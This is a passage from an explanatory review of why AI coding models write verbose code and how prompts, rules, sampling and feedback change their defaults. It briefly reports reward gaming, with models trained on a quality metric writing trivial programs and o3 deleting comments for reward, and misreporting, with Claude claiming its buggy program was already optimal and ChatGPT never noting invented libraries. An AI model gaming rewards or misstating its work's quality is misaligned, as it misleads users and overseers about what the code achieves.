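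In completion and editing, the judges instead gave too little weight to clear and explicit code. In one pair of functions for analysing share prices, five of eight judges preferred the more minimal version, which handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the version that set the first day's result on a separate line. In another pair, the judges preferred more error handling and fewer comments than the developer did, so a judge can favour extra checks without favouring longer code in general.

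The judges were also poor at predicting what developers wanted. The best judge was only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, depending on the task. Mittal and colleagues found that on a small set of editing tasks, the majority choice of human annotators matched the original user's choice only 66.7% of the time.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, studied disagreements of this kind directly. They had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of working Python snippets that differed in one of four ways:

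- the share of lines with comments
- the number of separate functions and modules relative to the length of the code
- readability
- complexity, meaning how quickly the running time and memory use grow with the input

None of these measures length, so the study can't show whether experts or models prefer longer code. Comments add lines, but the experts disagreed strongly about them. In one example, a short function for Fibonacci numbers had one version with few comments and one with many. One expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, and two preferred the other.

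The models' preferences were also unstable. When GPT-5 chose between descriptions such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two snippets that matched them, its choices agreed only 25% of the time. It often changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Using such judgements as a reward would add a lot of noise, and there is little sign that it would consistently push a model towards more comments.

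### A failed test costs more than a useless check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, long code can become common even if nobody prefers it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple all-or-nothing reward for code that depends only on the tests and a time limit, not on the program's length.

Suppose a model writes a program that is correct on ordinary input with probability p. It can add a check for some unusual input, such as an empty list. Let h be the chance that the tests include this input and that the program would fail without the check. Let b be the chance that the check itself introduces a bug. The expected rewards are

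without the check: p(1 − h)

with the check: p(1 − b)

The check raises the expected reward whenever h is larger than b, however small both are. With p = 0.8, h = 0.02 and b = 0.001, the expected reward rises from 0.784 to 0.799, even though 98% of problems don't need the check.

Small gains add up over several checks. If the program could have ten such checks, each for a different kind of input, and the risks are independent, the expected reward is about 0.65 without them and 0.79 with them. A model that can't tell in advance which check will matter does best by adding all ten. If a check can never matter, so that h and b are both zero, the reward is the same with or without it, and training doesn't favour removing it.

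Other rewards change this balance. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes the share of tests passed as one of the most widely used rewards for code. Under this reward, if only one test in 20 contains the unusual input, missing it lowers the reward by 0.05 instead of eliminating it. In the example, the expected gain from a check falls to 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0008. If a faulty check breaks every test, the expected loss is also 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, so adding the check no longer raises the expected reward.

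Developers could also penalise each check. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a check gains 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.001), or about 0.015, so a penalty of 0.02 per check would outweigh the gain. But the same penalty would also remove some checks that users need. Rewards based on a single automatic measure of quality can fail more obviously. Some models covered in *Beyond Passing Tests* learned to write trivial programs, which have few faults because they do almost nothing.

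One programmer illustrated the effect of test rewards with two versions of breadth-first search, a method for finding the shortest distance from a set of starting points to every other point in a network. The version in the style of the original GPT-4 has 14 lines and is easy to follow, but it fails because the last line uses a variable that doesn't exist. The version in the style of Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 30 lines of code and 20 of comments and documentation. It works, but much of it is redundant. It imports three names it never uses, and it has a separate check for an empty list of starting points, although the main loop would give the same result. It also has a branch for finding a shorter path to a point it has already visited. That branch can never run on valid input, because breadth-first search reaches each point by a shortest path first.

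The programmer's explanation was that newer models have to write code that works the first time in training, which penalises bugs heavily and redundant checks hardly at all. This is an informal observation, since the two versions were meant to be typical of each model and were not recorded outputs from a controlled test. The explanation also doesn't cover all their differences. Changing the last line to "return distances" makes the short version work on valid input, and none of the added checks would have prevented the original mistake.

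Other people who discussed the comparison disagreed about how general the trend was and how hard it would be to reverse. One had seen OpenAI's o3 leave out comments and even delete existing ones, perhaps because shorter code earned a better reward. Another blamed poor quality control by companies in a hurry and thought better grading would solve the problem.

A third reply was that models in training never had to maintain the code they wrote. This could explain repeated code, which extra checks can't explain. Copying a block is a quick way to pass the current tests, but anyone who later needs to change that code has to change every copy. If training ends each task once the tests have run, the reward doesn't reflect this later work. This explanation fits the results of SlopCodeBench, where copying caused most of the growth in verbosity as agents extended their own programs.

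### A training formula that favours long wrong answers

Some of the extra length may come from the arithmetic of training. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Leaving out some details, GRPO then adjusts the probability of every token in the response with a weight of

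A / |o|

where |o| is the number of tokens in the response. Take two wrong responses that both have an advantage of −1. If one has 200 tokens, each token gets a weight of −0.005. If the other has 2,000, each gets −0.0005, so training discourages the tokens of the long response only a tenth as strongly. For correct responses the division works the other way and favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues (not the team that modelled Stack Overflow votes) identified this bias in 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports their finding that it artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Dividing by the same constant for every response would remove the difference.

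However, the formula counts the whole response, and most of a reasoning model's response can be reasoning that never becomes part of the program. A model could reason for thousands of tokens and then write ten lines of code. *Beyond Passing Tests*, which covers research up to October 2026, found no study that directly measured whether long reasoning leads to long code.

### What model makers say about over-engineering

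Model makers' instructions show which kinds of excess code they think are common enough to warn about. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, guidance for Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced in a third-party prompt library, tells the model not to add features, options or clean-up work that nobody asked for. It also tells the model not to write error handling for situations that can't occur, and to check input only where it enters the system, for example from a user or an outside service. The faults it warns against are much the same as those in the longer breadth-first search.

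Anthropic also used to limit comments in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the old system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) barred comments by default and never allowed more than one short line. Older models' comments were often incorrect, so the company accepted that this rule was sometimes wrong. In July 2026 it announced that it had removed more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The new instruction is to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code.

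This suggests that Anthropic expects newer models to judge for themselves how many comments a program needs. But the company did not report any measurements of redundant code, and it still addresses excess in its guidance. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "task scope and over-verification" among the differences between Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models. The guide also says that this model's replies are longer, and that changing its effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them.

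OpenAI advises developers who build coding agents with GPT-5.5 to be explicit about reusing code. That advice would make sense if the model tended to write new code where a project already had a suitable function. OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting and recommends the low value for concise responses, but a concise response may not contain a concise program.

Companies have little reason to warn customers about faults their models don't have, so this guidance is fair evidence that over-engineering occurs, though it doesn't identify the cause.

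### How much each cause can explain

We know of no experiment that trained models differing in only one of these causes and then counted the redundant lines, so how much each cause contributes is a matter of judgement. For current agents, test rewards are the most likely source of needless checks, and training on tasks that end before any maintenance is the most likely source of repeated code. Both explanations fit the kind of excess that researchers and programmers describe, but the evidence for them is indirect. Verbosity fell between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5, so developers can counteract the tendency.

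Length bias has the best experimental support of all the causes, but most of that evidence comes from prose. It probably explains much of the text around the code and only a little of the code itself. Model judges could add to the effect, but on present evidence their preferences in code are too inconsistent for them to be a major cause.

Popular sources probably contribute some unused options, imports and tutorial-style comments. They can't explain most of the verbosity in agents' programs, because the human code that models learn from has less than half as much. The length term in GRPO may lengthen reasoning, but so far no evidence links it to longer programs.

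## What happens when the user asks again

A programmer who dislikes the first answer can ask again, and even a vague follow-up such as "do better" often produces better code. The follow-up changes the text the model responds to, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model could have given the better answer to the first prompt.

### Why a second message changes the answer

A model's only record of its earlier work is the text of the conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the whole conversation to the model, which continues it. Willison (2025), in *Can LLMs write better code*, points out that the prompt "write better code" therefore amounts to showing the model some code and asking for improvements. It makes little difference that the model wrote the code itself.

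If q is the first request, a₁ the first answer and m the follow-up prompt, the model draws its second answer from

P(a₂ | q, a₁, m)

The follow-up changes which situation the model infers, just as mentioning the students in the first request would have. Even "do better" is a clue, because people who write it in reply to a working function usually want faster or more polished code, and few are teachers hoping for something simpler.

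The first answer also affects later ones. Programmers who revise code mostly keep its general approach, so a model trained on their work will tend to do the same. This tendency works against a follow-up that calls for a different approach.

### Four kinds of follow-up prompt

Follow-up prompts differ in how much they add to the conversation.

| Kind | Example | What it adds | What it leaves open |
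|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Do better" | The user wants a change | Which change |
| Request for a property | "Make it shorter" | A direction | What to give up for it |
| New fact | "My students don't know logarithms" | A need the first request left out | Faults unrelated to that need |
| Error report | "999,999 gives 1000.0 kB" | A case where the code fails | Cases nobody has tried |

When the user asks again without adding any details, the model can fix weaknesses that are visible in the code itself, such as a slow loop or a confusing name, but the request gives it no information about the students.

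Asking for code with a particular property works when the user already knows what is wrong. "Make it shorter" might well have led the model to remove the useless helper from the 24-line encoding function described earlier. But the shortest byte-count function is the logarithmic one, so the same request would not help the teacher.

A new fact can change which of two working solutions a model chooses, but only if the fact is specific enough for the model to use. Similarly, a list of safer library versions helped models far more than a warning to avoid vulnerable versions.

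An error report can fix code that doesn't work. It can't reveal that working code is unsuitable.

### The teacher's function after three messages

Here is how the teacher's conversation might go, with invented replies. The model's first answer is the logarithmic function:

```java
static String readable(long bytes) {
    if (bytes < 1000) return bytes + " B";
    int e = (int) (Math.log(bytes) / Math.log(1000));
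    return String.format("%.1f %cB",
        bytes / Math.pow(1000, e), "kMGTPE".charAt(e - 1));
}
```

The teacher asks for something better, without saying in what way, and gets this:

```java
public final class ByteFormatter {
    private static final int BASE = 1000;
    private static final String PREFIXES = "kMGTPE";

    public static String format(long bytes) {
        if (bytes < 0) {
            throw new IllegalArgumentException("negative size");
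        }
        if (bytes < BASE) {
            return bytes + " B";
        }
        int exponent = (int) (Math.log(bytes) / Math.log(BASE));
        return String.format("%.1f %cB",
            bytes / Math.pow(BASE, exponent),
            PREFIXES.charAt(exponent - 1));
    }
}
```

The new code has clearer names and rejects negative numbers, but it is more than twice as long and uses the same method. The students still need logarithms to follow it, and it still formats 999,999 bytes as "1000.0 kB".

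Next, the teacher explains that the students are in their third week and know loops but not logarithms. This time the model changes the method:

```java
static String readable(long bytes) {
    String[] units = {"GB", "MB", "kB"};
    long size = 1_000_000_000;
    for (String unit : units) {
        if (bytes >= size) {
            return String.format("%.1f %s", (double) bytes / size, unit);
        }
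        size = size / 1000;
    }
    return bytes + " B";
}
```

This version suits the class, but it has the same bug, because the teacher's new fact had nothing to do with rounding. A third message that reports the wrong output could lead the model to change one line:

```java
if (bytes >= size - size / 20_000) {
```

This lowers the limit for megabytes from 1,000,000 to 999,950, the first count that would round up to 1000.0 kB. The output for 999,999 is now "1.0 MB". The new line is also the hardest to explain to beginners, so the teacher might reasonably leave the bug in and discuss it in class.

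### "Write better code", four times

Max Woolf, a data scientist, tried the bare request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *write better code* (2025). The program had to take a list of a million random integers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The model's first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. Woolf then sent the message "write better code" four times.

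In a second run, Woolf gave the model specific instructions from the start: plan the optimizations first, use efficient algorithms, use parallel processing where appropriate and leave out unnecessary code. Woolf also threatened a $100 fine for code that was not fully optimized, and said in each of the first three follow-ups that the fine was due. The table shows how many times faster each program was than the very first one.

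| Answer | "Write better code" | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 59 |
| Second | 2.7 | 9.1, wrong digit sums |
| Third | 5.1, after repairs | 65, wrong digit sums, after repairs |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 100, wrong digit sums, after repairs |
| Fifth | 100 | 95, after repairs |

The bare requests led to improvements. The second program calculated every possible digit sum once, then looked up the results. The third split the work between several processes, but it crashed until Woolf fixed it. The fourth went back to a slower way of adding digits and gained a class just to hold the result. The last used Numba, a library that compiles Python functions into fast machine code, and finished in about 6 milliseconds.

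The last program also had what Claude called "enterprise-level features", which nobody had asked for. It logged measurements to a monitoring system, handled forced shutdowns and displayed its timings in a formatted table. "Better" can mean faster, sturdier or more professional, and Claude tried to make the program all three.

With specific instructions, the first answer was already 59 times faster than the original program, and shorter. The follow-ups in this run added hardly any information, and the second answer introduced a serious bug by adding up each number's digits in hexadecimal (base 16) instead of decimal. The decimal digits of 3,999 add up to 30, but in hexadecimal the number is F9F, whose digits add up to 15 + 9 + 15 = 39. The bug remained until Woolf pointed it out in the last follow-up. Only the first and last programs were correct, so the speeds of the ones in between mean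 little.

These runs show that one detailed request can achieve most of what took four vague ones. But they were single conversations with one model that is now two years old, and the second run changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the rules, the plan or the fine contributed.

Readers soon found a shortcut that the model had missed in both runs. A number can affect the result only if it is smaller than the smallest match so far or larger than the largest. Checking this before adding up the digits cut one reader's running time from about 550 to 70 milliseconds.

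Another reader noticed that the answer is almost always the same. The smallest number in the range with a digit sum of 30 is 3,999 and the largest is 99,930. Each is missing from a list of a million random numbers with a probability of only

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045

A program can therefore look for these two numbers first and return 95,931 if it finds both. The reader asked OpenAI's o1 for tricks that would make the common case fast, and it wrote the obvious loop. But when the reader asked which result was most probable, o1 worked it out and could then easily rewrite the program. The reader had to understand the problem to ask this more useful question.

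### When a model checks its own answer

A user can also ask the model to look for mistakes without naming any. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched.

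| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing made the answers worse on both tests. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but its changes more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The common-sense test offered several plausible options, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review itself pushed the model towards another.

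A little arithmetic shows why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, c the chance that a review spoils a correct answer, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The share of correct answers after the review is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy after a review is higher than a only if r/c is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-4's 95.5% in mathematics, a review has to be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the software stops at the first correct answer, c is zero and reviewing can't lower accuracy.

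Huang and colleagues also explained some earlier reports of successful self-correction. In a writing task with constraints, the request for feedback contained instructions that the original prompt had left out. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, self-correction lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1. The earlier gains had come from the added instructions, which would have been more useful in the first prompt.

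These results are old, and they concern reasoning rather than code. But the same arithmetic applies to any model. As first answers improve, asking again can fix fewer wrong answers and spoil more right ones.

### What a failed test adds

When a model reviews its own code, it works from the same text and knowledge that produced the code. If it missed the rounding problem the first time, it may easily miss it again. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) cites research in which models could not reliably check their own code against a written description. A failed test adds a fact, such as the wrong output for 999,999. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls a failing test an executable counterexample. The software can also use tests to decide when to stop, which protects code that already passes.

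Fixing code after it fails is harder. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and two weaker models write Python programs, run them against tests, explain any failure and try again. The researchers compared the results with those from the same number of fresh attempts.

GPT-4 gained little from repair on APPS, a set of harder programming problems. Ten first attempts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh attempts, and two first attempts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22. Repeated repairs were a poor use of the available attempts if none of the first attempts was close to a solution.

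Poor explanations of the failures held repair back. When people, rather than GPT-4, explained why programs failed, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The weaker models also repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanations. An error message usually shows a symptom, and a person or model still has to find the cause.

Newer models make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of short Python problems, and repairing code with error messages improved every model's results. Olausson and colleagues had found that repair could harm weaker models, but they tested models from 2022 and 2023.

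Correct feedback can still lead to worse code. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of programs for combinatorics problems, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family got one follow-up message for each program that failed an example, listing the failing inputs with the expected and actual results. The share of solved tasks rose from 37.8% to 42.7%, but 274 programs got worse while 385 improved. For the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share rose by only 1.6 percentage points.

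An improvement after an error message doesn't prove that the message helped, because a second attempt might have succeeded anyway. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this on small code models by replacing the error details with a bare notice that the attempt was wrong, which worked just as well. For models below 7 billion parameters, starting again without seeing the failed program was more accurate and took less compute than repairing it, because models that saw the program stayed too close to it. Adding material from other tasks to the prompt didn't have the same effect, so the cause wasn't prompt length.

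Small models probably can't make much use of an error message, so this result may not hold for the leading models of 2026. It does suggest starting a new conversation when any model keeps returning variants of the same faulty program.

Tests written by the model give weaker protection. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that such tests are often tied to the faulty code they accompany. A model that misses the case of 999,999 bytes in the function will probably miss it in the tests too.

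### Follow-ups and fresh answers at equal cost

Asking a model to revise its work takes more calls than asking for a single answer, so comparing the two is unfair. Suppose one answer is good 40% of the time and the user can recognise a good one. A critique and a revision bring the total to three calls. Three independent answers would include at least one good one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so revision is the better use of three calls only if the revised answer is good more often than that.

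Prashank Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* found that few researchers make this comparison. Of the 628 studies it reviewed, only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. Three involved further training, so Kadam could test them only on the two Google Gemma models.

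One of the ten was best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers the same request n times without seeing its earlier answers. Software discards the programs that fail the examples in the prompt. It ranks the rest with code analyzers, which check for untidy or insecure code without running it, and picks the program with the fewest warnings, giving more weight to serious ones.

The table shows some results for Claude Opus 5.5 with four calls, alongside those for a single answer. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own code and revises it.

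| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Quality rating (1–5) | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 21.4 | 4.30 | 58.5% |
| Instructions to write good code | 20.0 | 4.42 | 55.1% |
| Self-Refine | 20.5 | 4.31 | 59.5% |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 4.47 | 60.6% |
| Analyzer feedback | 7.8 | 4.53 | 61.5% |
| Best-of-n | 15.3 | 4.73 | 60.5% |

The first column favours best-of-n and analyzer feedback, because both methods use analyzer warnings. So Kadam also compared the methods on four measures not used in the ranking, which gave 16 comparisons across the four models. Best-of-n did at least as well as Self-Refine in 15 of them, and at least as well as a separate reviewer in 13. The quality ratings came from Claude Opus 5.5 itself, but ratings from a second model judge and two humans gave no reason to prefer Self-Refine.

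The instructions to write good code performed worst without the ranking. With a single call, they raised warnings per 1,000 lines by 4.0 to 7.1, depending on the model. The programs were also 9 to 14% longer, while their complexity and quality ratings hardly changed. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, a prompt that listed specific bad habits made code much less verbose. The two studies measured different things, but a list of things to avoid probably helps a model more than a general request for quality.

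On all four models, analyzer feedback led to over 60% fewer warnings than a single answer, but lower quality ratings than best-of-n. Models mainly use outside feedback to fix the faults it lists, and a program with fewer warnings isn't necessarily easier to read.

Current models can also break working code when they revise it. On DeepSWE, a set of large tasks in existing software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks with a single run and 68.5% with Self-Refine. That drop is only just outside the margin of error, and none of the other 12 models tested showed a clear drop. On recent contest problems, no technique made a clear difference to correctness.

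A broader test compared 66 published techniques on one of the Gemma models. By simple averages, 51 of them improved on a single answer. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse than best-of-n.

Kadam matched the number of calls but not the amount of text. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token and reached a similar conclusion for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection. At 7 billion parameters, the methods that rewrote answers were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind.

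Best-of-n doesn't solve the teacher's problem, though. If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of producing the loop, four attempts will include at least one loop 76% of the time, but the software ranks the programs by analyzer warnings rather than by whether third-week students can read them.

### Revisions that make code worse

Each revision can introduce a fault. If a revision has a 3% chance of adding a security flaw and nobody removes the flaws, the code has a 26% chance of containing at least one added flaw after ten revisions. Shukla and Joshi (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, examined 400 code samples from 40 rounds of "improvements" with four kinds of prompt. They found that security could get worse over successive rounds, and recommended that a person check the code between rounds.

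A request to improve security also works better when it is specific. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 1,126 real requests that had earlier led ChatGPT to write insecure code. Some prompts told the model to act as a security researcher, while others listed the flaws a scanner had found in ChatGPT's code. The flaws in the new code were significantly less severe when the prompt included the scanner's list than when it assigned the role.

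However, the measure is flawed because it averages the severity of the flaws found. A program with two severe flaws scores 5, and adding three minor ones makes it less secure but lowers its score to 2.6. The results with the scanner's list also did not differ significantly from those with the original request. The evidence for outside feedback is modest, and there is none for the role.

Models may also change code that was already good. f311a, a developer posting on the discussion site Hacker News in December 2025, judged 50 to 60% of models' general improvements to be useless. The developer found models good at finding bugs, but said they rarely called well-written code good enough and tried to turn simple functions into classes. This is one person's impression, but it fits what happened to Woolf's program. A request for improvements implies that the code needs some, and a model that accepts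 this will find something to change.

Models sometimes respond that no further improvement is possible, but this isn't always reliable. Late in Woolf's second run, Claude objected that the program had already reached the theoretical minimum running time, although the program was still adding up hexadecimal digits.

### When the facts arrive late

Even a useful fact helps less if the user gives it late. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several messages than when the first message contained them all. They lost some of their ability, but most of the drop came from less consistent results, and once a model had gone wrong, it did not recover.

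A later paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), argues that the loss occurs because models misjudge what the user wants when the request is incomplete, rather than because they lack ability. It reports that a method aimed at this problem recovered much of the loss.

Defaults could contribute to such misunderstandings. By the time the user supplies the missing facts, the conversation already contains code based on common assumptions, and that code influences the next answer. The teacher would probably do better to start again with a request that mentions the students than to mention them after the model has written a logarithmic function.

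### What people ask to change

Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied 82,843 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote code. When the first message named no programming language, more than a third of the code was in Python. Some users then asked for another language, most often C++, C or Java. Python was still the language users requested most in follow-ups, so ChatGPT had sometimes chosen another language when they wanted Python.

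Users easily notice the programming language, and one who needs Java will reject Python at once. They paid much less attention to less visible defaults. Most follow-ups were requests for bug fixes or more code, and few were for faster code. In 1,214 English conversations where a scanner had flagged ChatGPT's code, only six follow-ups concerned security. A program sorted the messages into categories, so the counts are approximate. They also leave out users who corrected the code themselves.

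ChatGPT sometimes imported libraries that did not exist, and users reported the resulting errors. In the English conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues read, users kept asking about the error messages. None suspected that the library was invented, and ChatGPT never pointed it out.

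## Rules, examples and checks that change the default

Guidance that is present from the start can change the model's first answer, which a follow-up prompt cannot do. This guidance can be a written rule, a page of documentation or the code already in the project.

### Six choices with two correct answers

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this kind of guidance changes a coding agent's default. They built a small Python web service with six functions, each in its own file, for creating, updating and listing tasks and projects. The agents had to add a function that returns a single task. The researchers picked six details that a programmer could correctly write in two ways, and their hidden tests accepted both.

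| Detail | The agents' default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | a number, 1 | text, "1" |
| Field name | project_id | projectId |
| Response | the task's data alone | the data wrapped in a "data" field |
| Name of a true-or-false field | completed | is_completed |
| Error for a missing task | returned directly | raised for a central handler to convert |
| Label for each priority | looked up in a dictionary | chosen by a chain of "if" tests |

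The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent ran 15 times in every condition it was tested in, and the study had 5,625 runs in total.

The researchers first removed the six existing functions, so the agents had no examples to follow. The agents chose the default in the middle column in 359 of 360 runs, all except one Sonnet run that did not use a dictionary. Models from two companies therefore shared the same six defaults.

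Zhu and colleagues attribute this to directness rather than popularity. Each default is the simplest way to express the task, while the alternatives add a step such as a conversion or a wrapper. Popularity may contribute, since names like project_id are standard Python style, but the study did not count how often either version appears in public code. The data model left in the service, which stored identifiers as numbers, may also have contributed. The result is good evidence of shared defaults but weak evidence about their cause.

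### Consistent defaults that change easily

The researchers then restored the six functions, which were written in the opposite way to the default, and the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. The odds went from 359 to 1 in favour of the default to 359 to 1 against it, a factor of 359², or about 129,000.

A default can therefore be very consistent but still easy to change, since sampling and post-training can make a model almost always pick an option that was only modestly more likely than the others. For these choices, six short files were enough to reverse the default.

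However, the agents were also told to follow the conventions of the existing code, which must account for some of the change. Zhu and colleagues ran a further test, with no guidance about the choice, in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 working solutions that they could classify followed the existing functions for the same type of data.

The response format was harder to change. When the existing functions wrapped their data, the agents did so in only 148 of 210 runs (70%). In the Go project, Sonnet didn't wrap the data in any of its 30 runs, although all the relevant functions did. Some defaults are evidently harder to change than others, and the difficulty of changing the same default can vary between projects.

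### Where the examples are

The number of examples affected the agents' choices, but their location had a larger effect. In the Python service, the share of agents' solutions that used the alternative was 0% when the researchers changed none of the three task files, 21% when they changed one, 49% when they changed two and 96% when they changed all three. When they changed all three project files instead, the share was only 4%. In all 45 Sonnet runs where project files used text identifiers, those files appeared in the agent's context, and in 22 of those runs the agent explicitly discussed the conflict, so the agents had not simply overlooked the files.

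Moving the examples between task files could also reverse the result. GPT-6 Sol never used text identifiers when the two examples were in the files for creating and updating tasks, but it used them in all 15 runs when the examples were in the files for updating and listing tasks. For field names, one example in the listing file led Sonnet to adopt the alternative in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other task files had no effect. Placement had no clear effect on Opus's choice of identifiers.

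Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the listing file was so influential. One likely reason is that listing tasks is the existing job most similar to returning a single task. The jump from 0 to 15 also fits a sharpened choice. Suppose the probability of text identifiers rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and sampling and post-training together raise both options' probabilities to the power 10. The share of runs with text identifiers rises from under 2% to over 98%.

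Each extra copy of a snippet in the pretraining data makes a model somewhat more likely to produce it. Within a project, though, a single example in a closely related file can influence the model more than several others. A programmer can use this to change a default, but an agent may also copy a bad practice from the nearest file. Models completing code used deprecated calls far more often when the surrounding code did.

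### A written rule and a code example

Zhu and colleagues tried to make Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol depart from the existing code on two of the details, identifiers and response format. All six functions in that code used one version of the detail, and they varied how the request asked for the other. A run succeeded if the new code passed the tests and used the requested version.

| Guidance in the request | Successful runs |
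|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the version to use and said it took precedence over the existing code. The code example was a short snippet with no comment about priority. GPT-6 Sol followed the snippet every time, but Sonnet followed it in 8 of 15 runs for the response format and in none for identifiers. An unexplained snippet conflicts with six other examples, and the agent has to guess which to follow. The experiment can't show how much of the rule's advantage came from stating the priority, because it didn't include a rule without that statement.

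The rule worked equally well in a context file, which holds standing instructions that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The file is named CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the context file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

These results concern small conventions. Changing a number to text takes one short expression, while replacing a logarithm with a loop changes the method, and choosing another architecture changes the whole program. The agents also had clear instructions about which version to prefer. If the teacher writes "use a loop, not a logarithm", the agent will probably comply, but the teacher must already have found the best-suited answer to write that instruction.

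The teacher could instead write a rule describing what the students know. This requires no knowledge of the alternatives, but Zhu and colleagues did not test such rules.

### Rules in everyday projects

Agents follow rules less reliably in ordinary work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected context files from 268 projects and the changes agents later made there. They wrote scripts to check compliance with 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

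The split between "always" and "never" is partly a result of limited data, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, but it remained among instructions that applied to at least five. The scripts are a bigger weakness, because a manual check found that only 71% of them tested the instruction correctly. The study also didn't test agents without the context file, so some of the instructions they "followed" may describe what they would have done anyway.

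The wording of a rule can also matter. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the context files of 86 tasks. It required the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
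|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify..." | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify... without" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A direct instruction worked better than a conditional one for every model, although the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next was too small to be meaningful. The test used only one phrasing of each, so other differences in wording may have contributed.

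The rates are much lower than the 59 of 60 in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but the test was stricter. If an agent adds the required comment to each function 95% of the time and changes five functions, it complies fully in only 77% of sessions. The comment also had nothing to do with the task, while the rule about identifiers applied to the function the agent had to write.

Rules about tools seem to work well. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the context file named it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv may also be better suited to it, so the file may not explain the whole difference. Context files did not significantly change the share of tasks the agents solved, and they raised costs by more than 20%. They are therefore more useful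 for changing a particular default than for improving an agent's overall performance.

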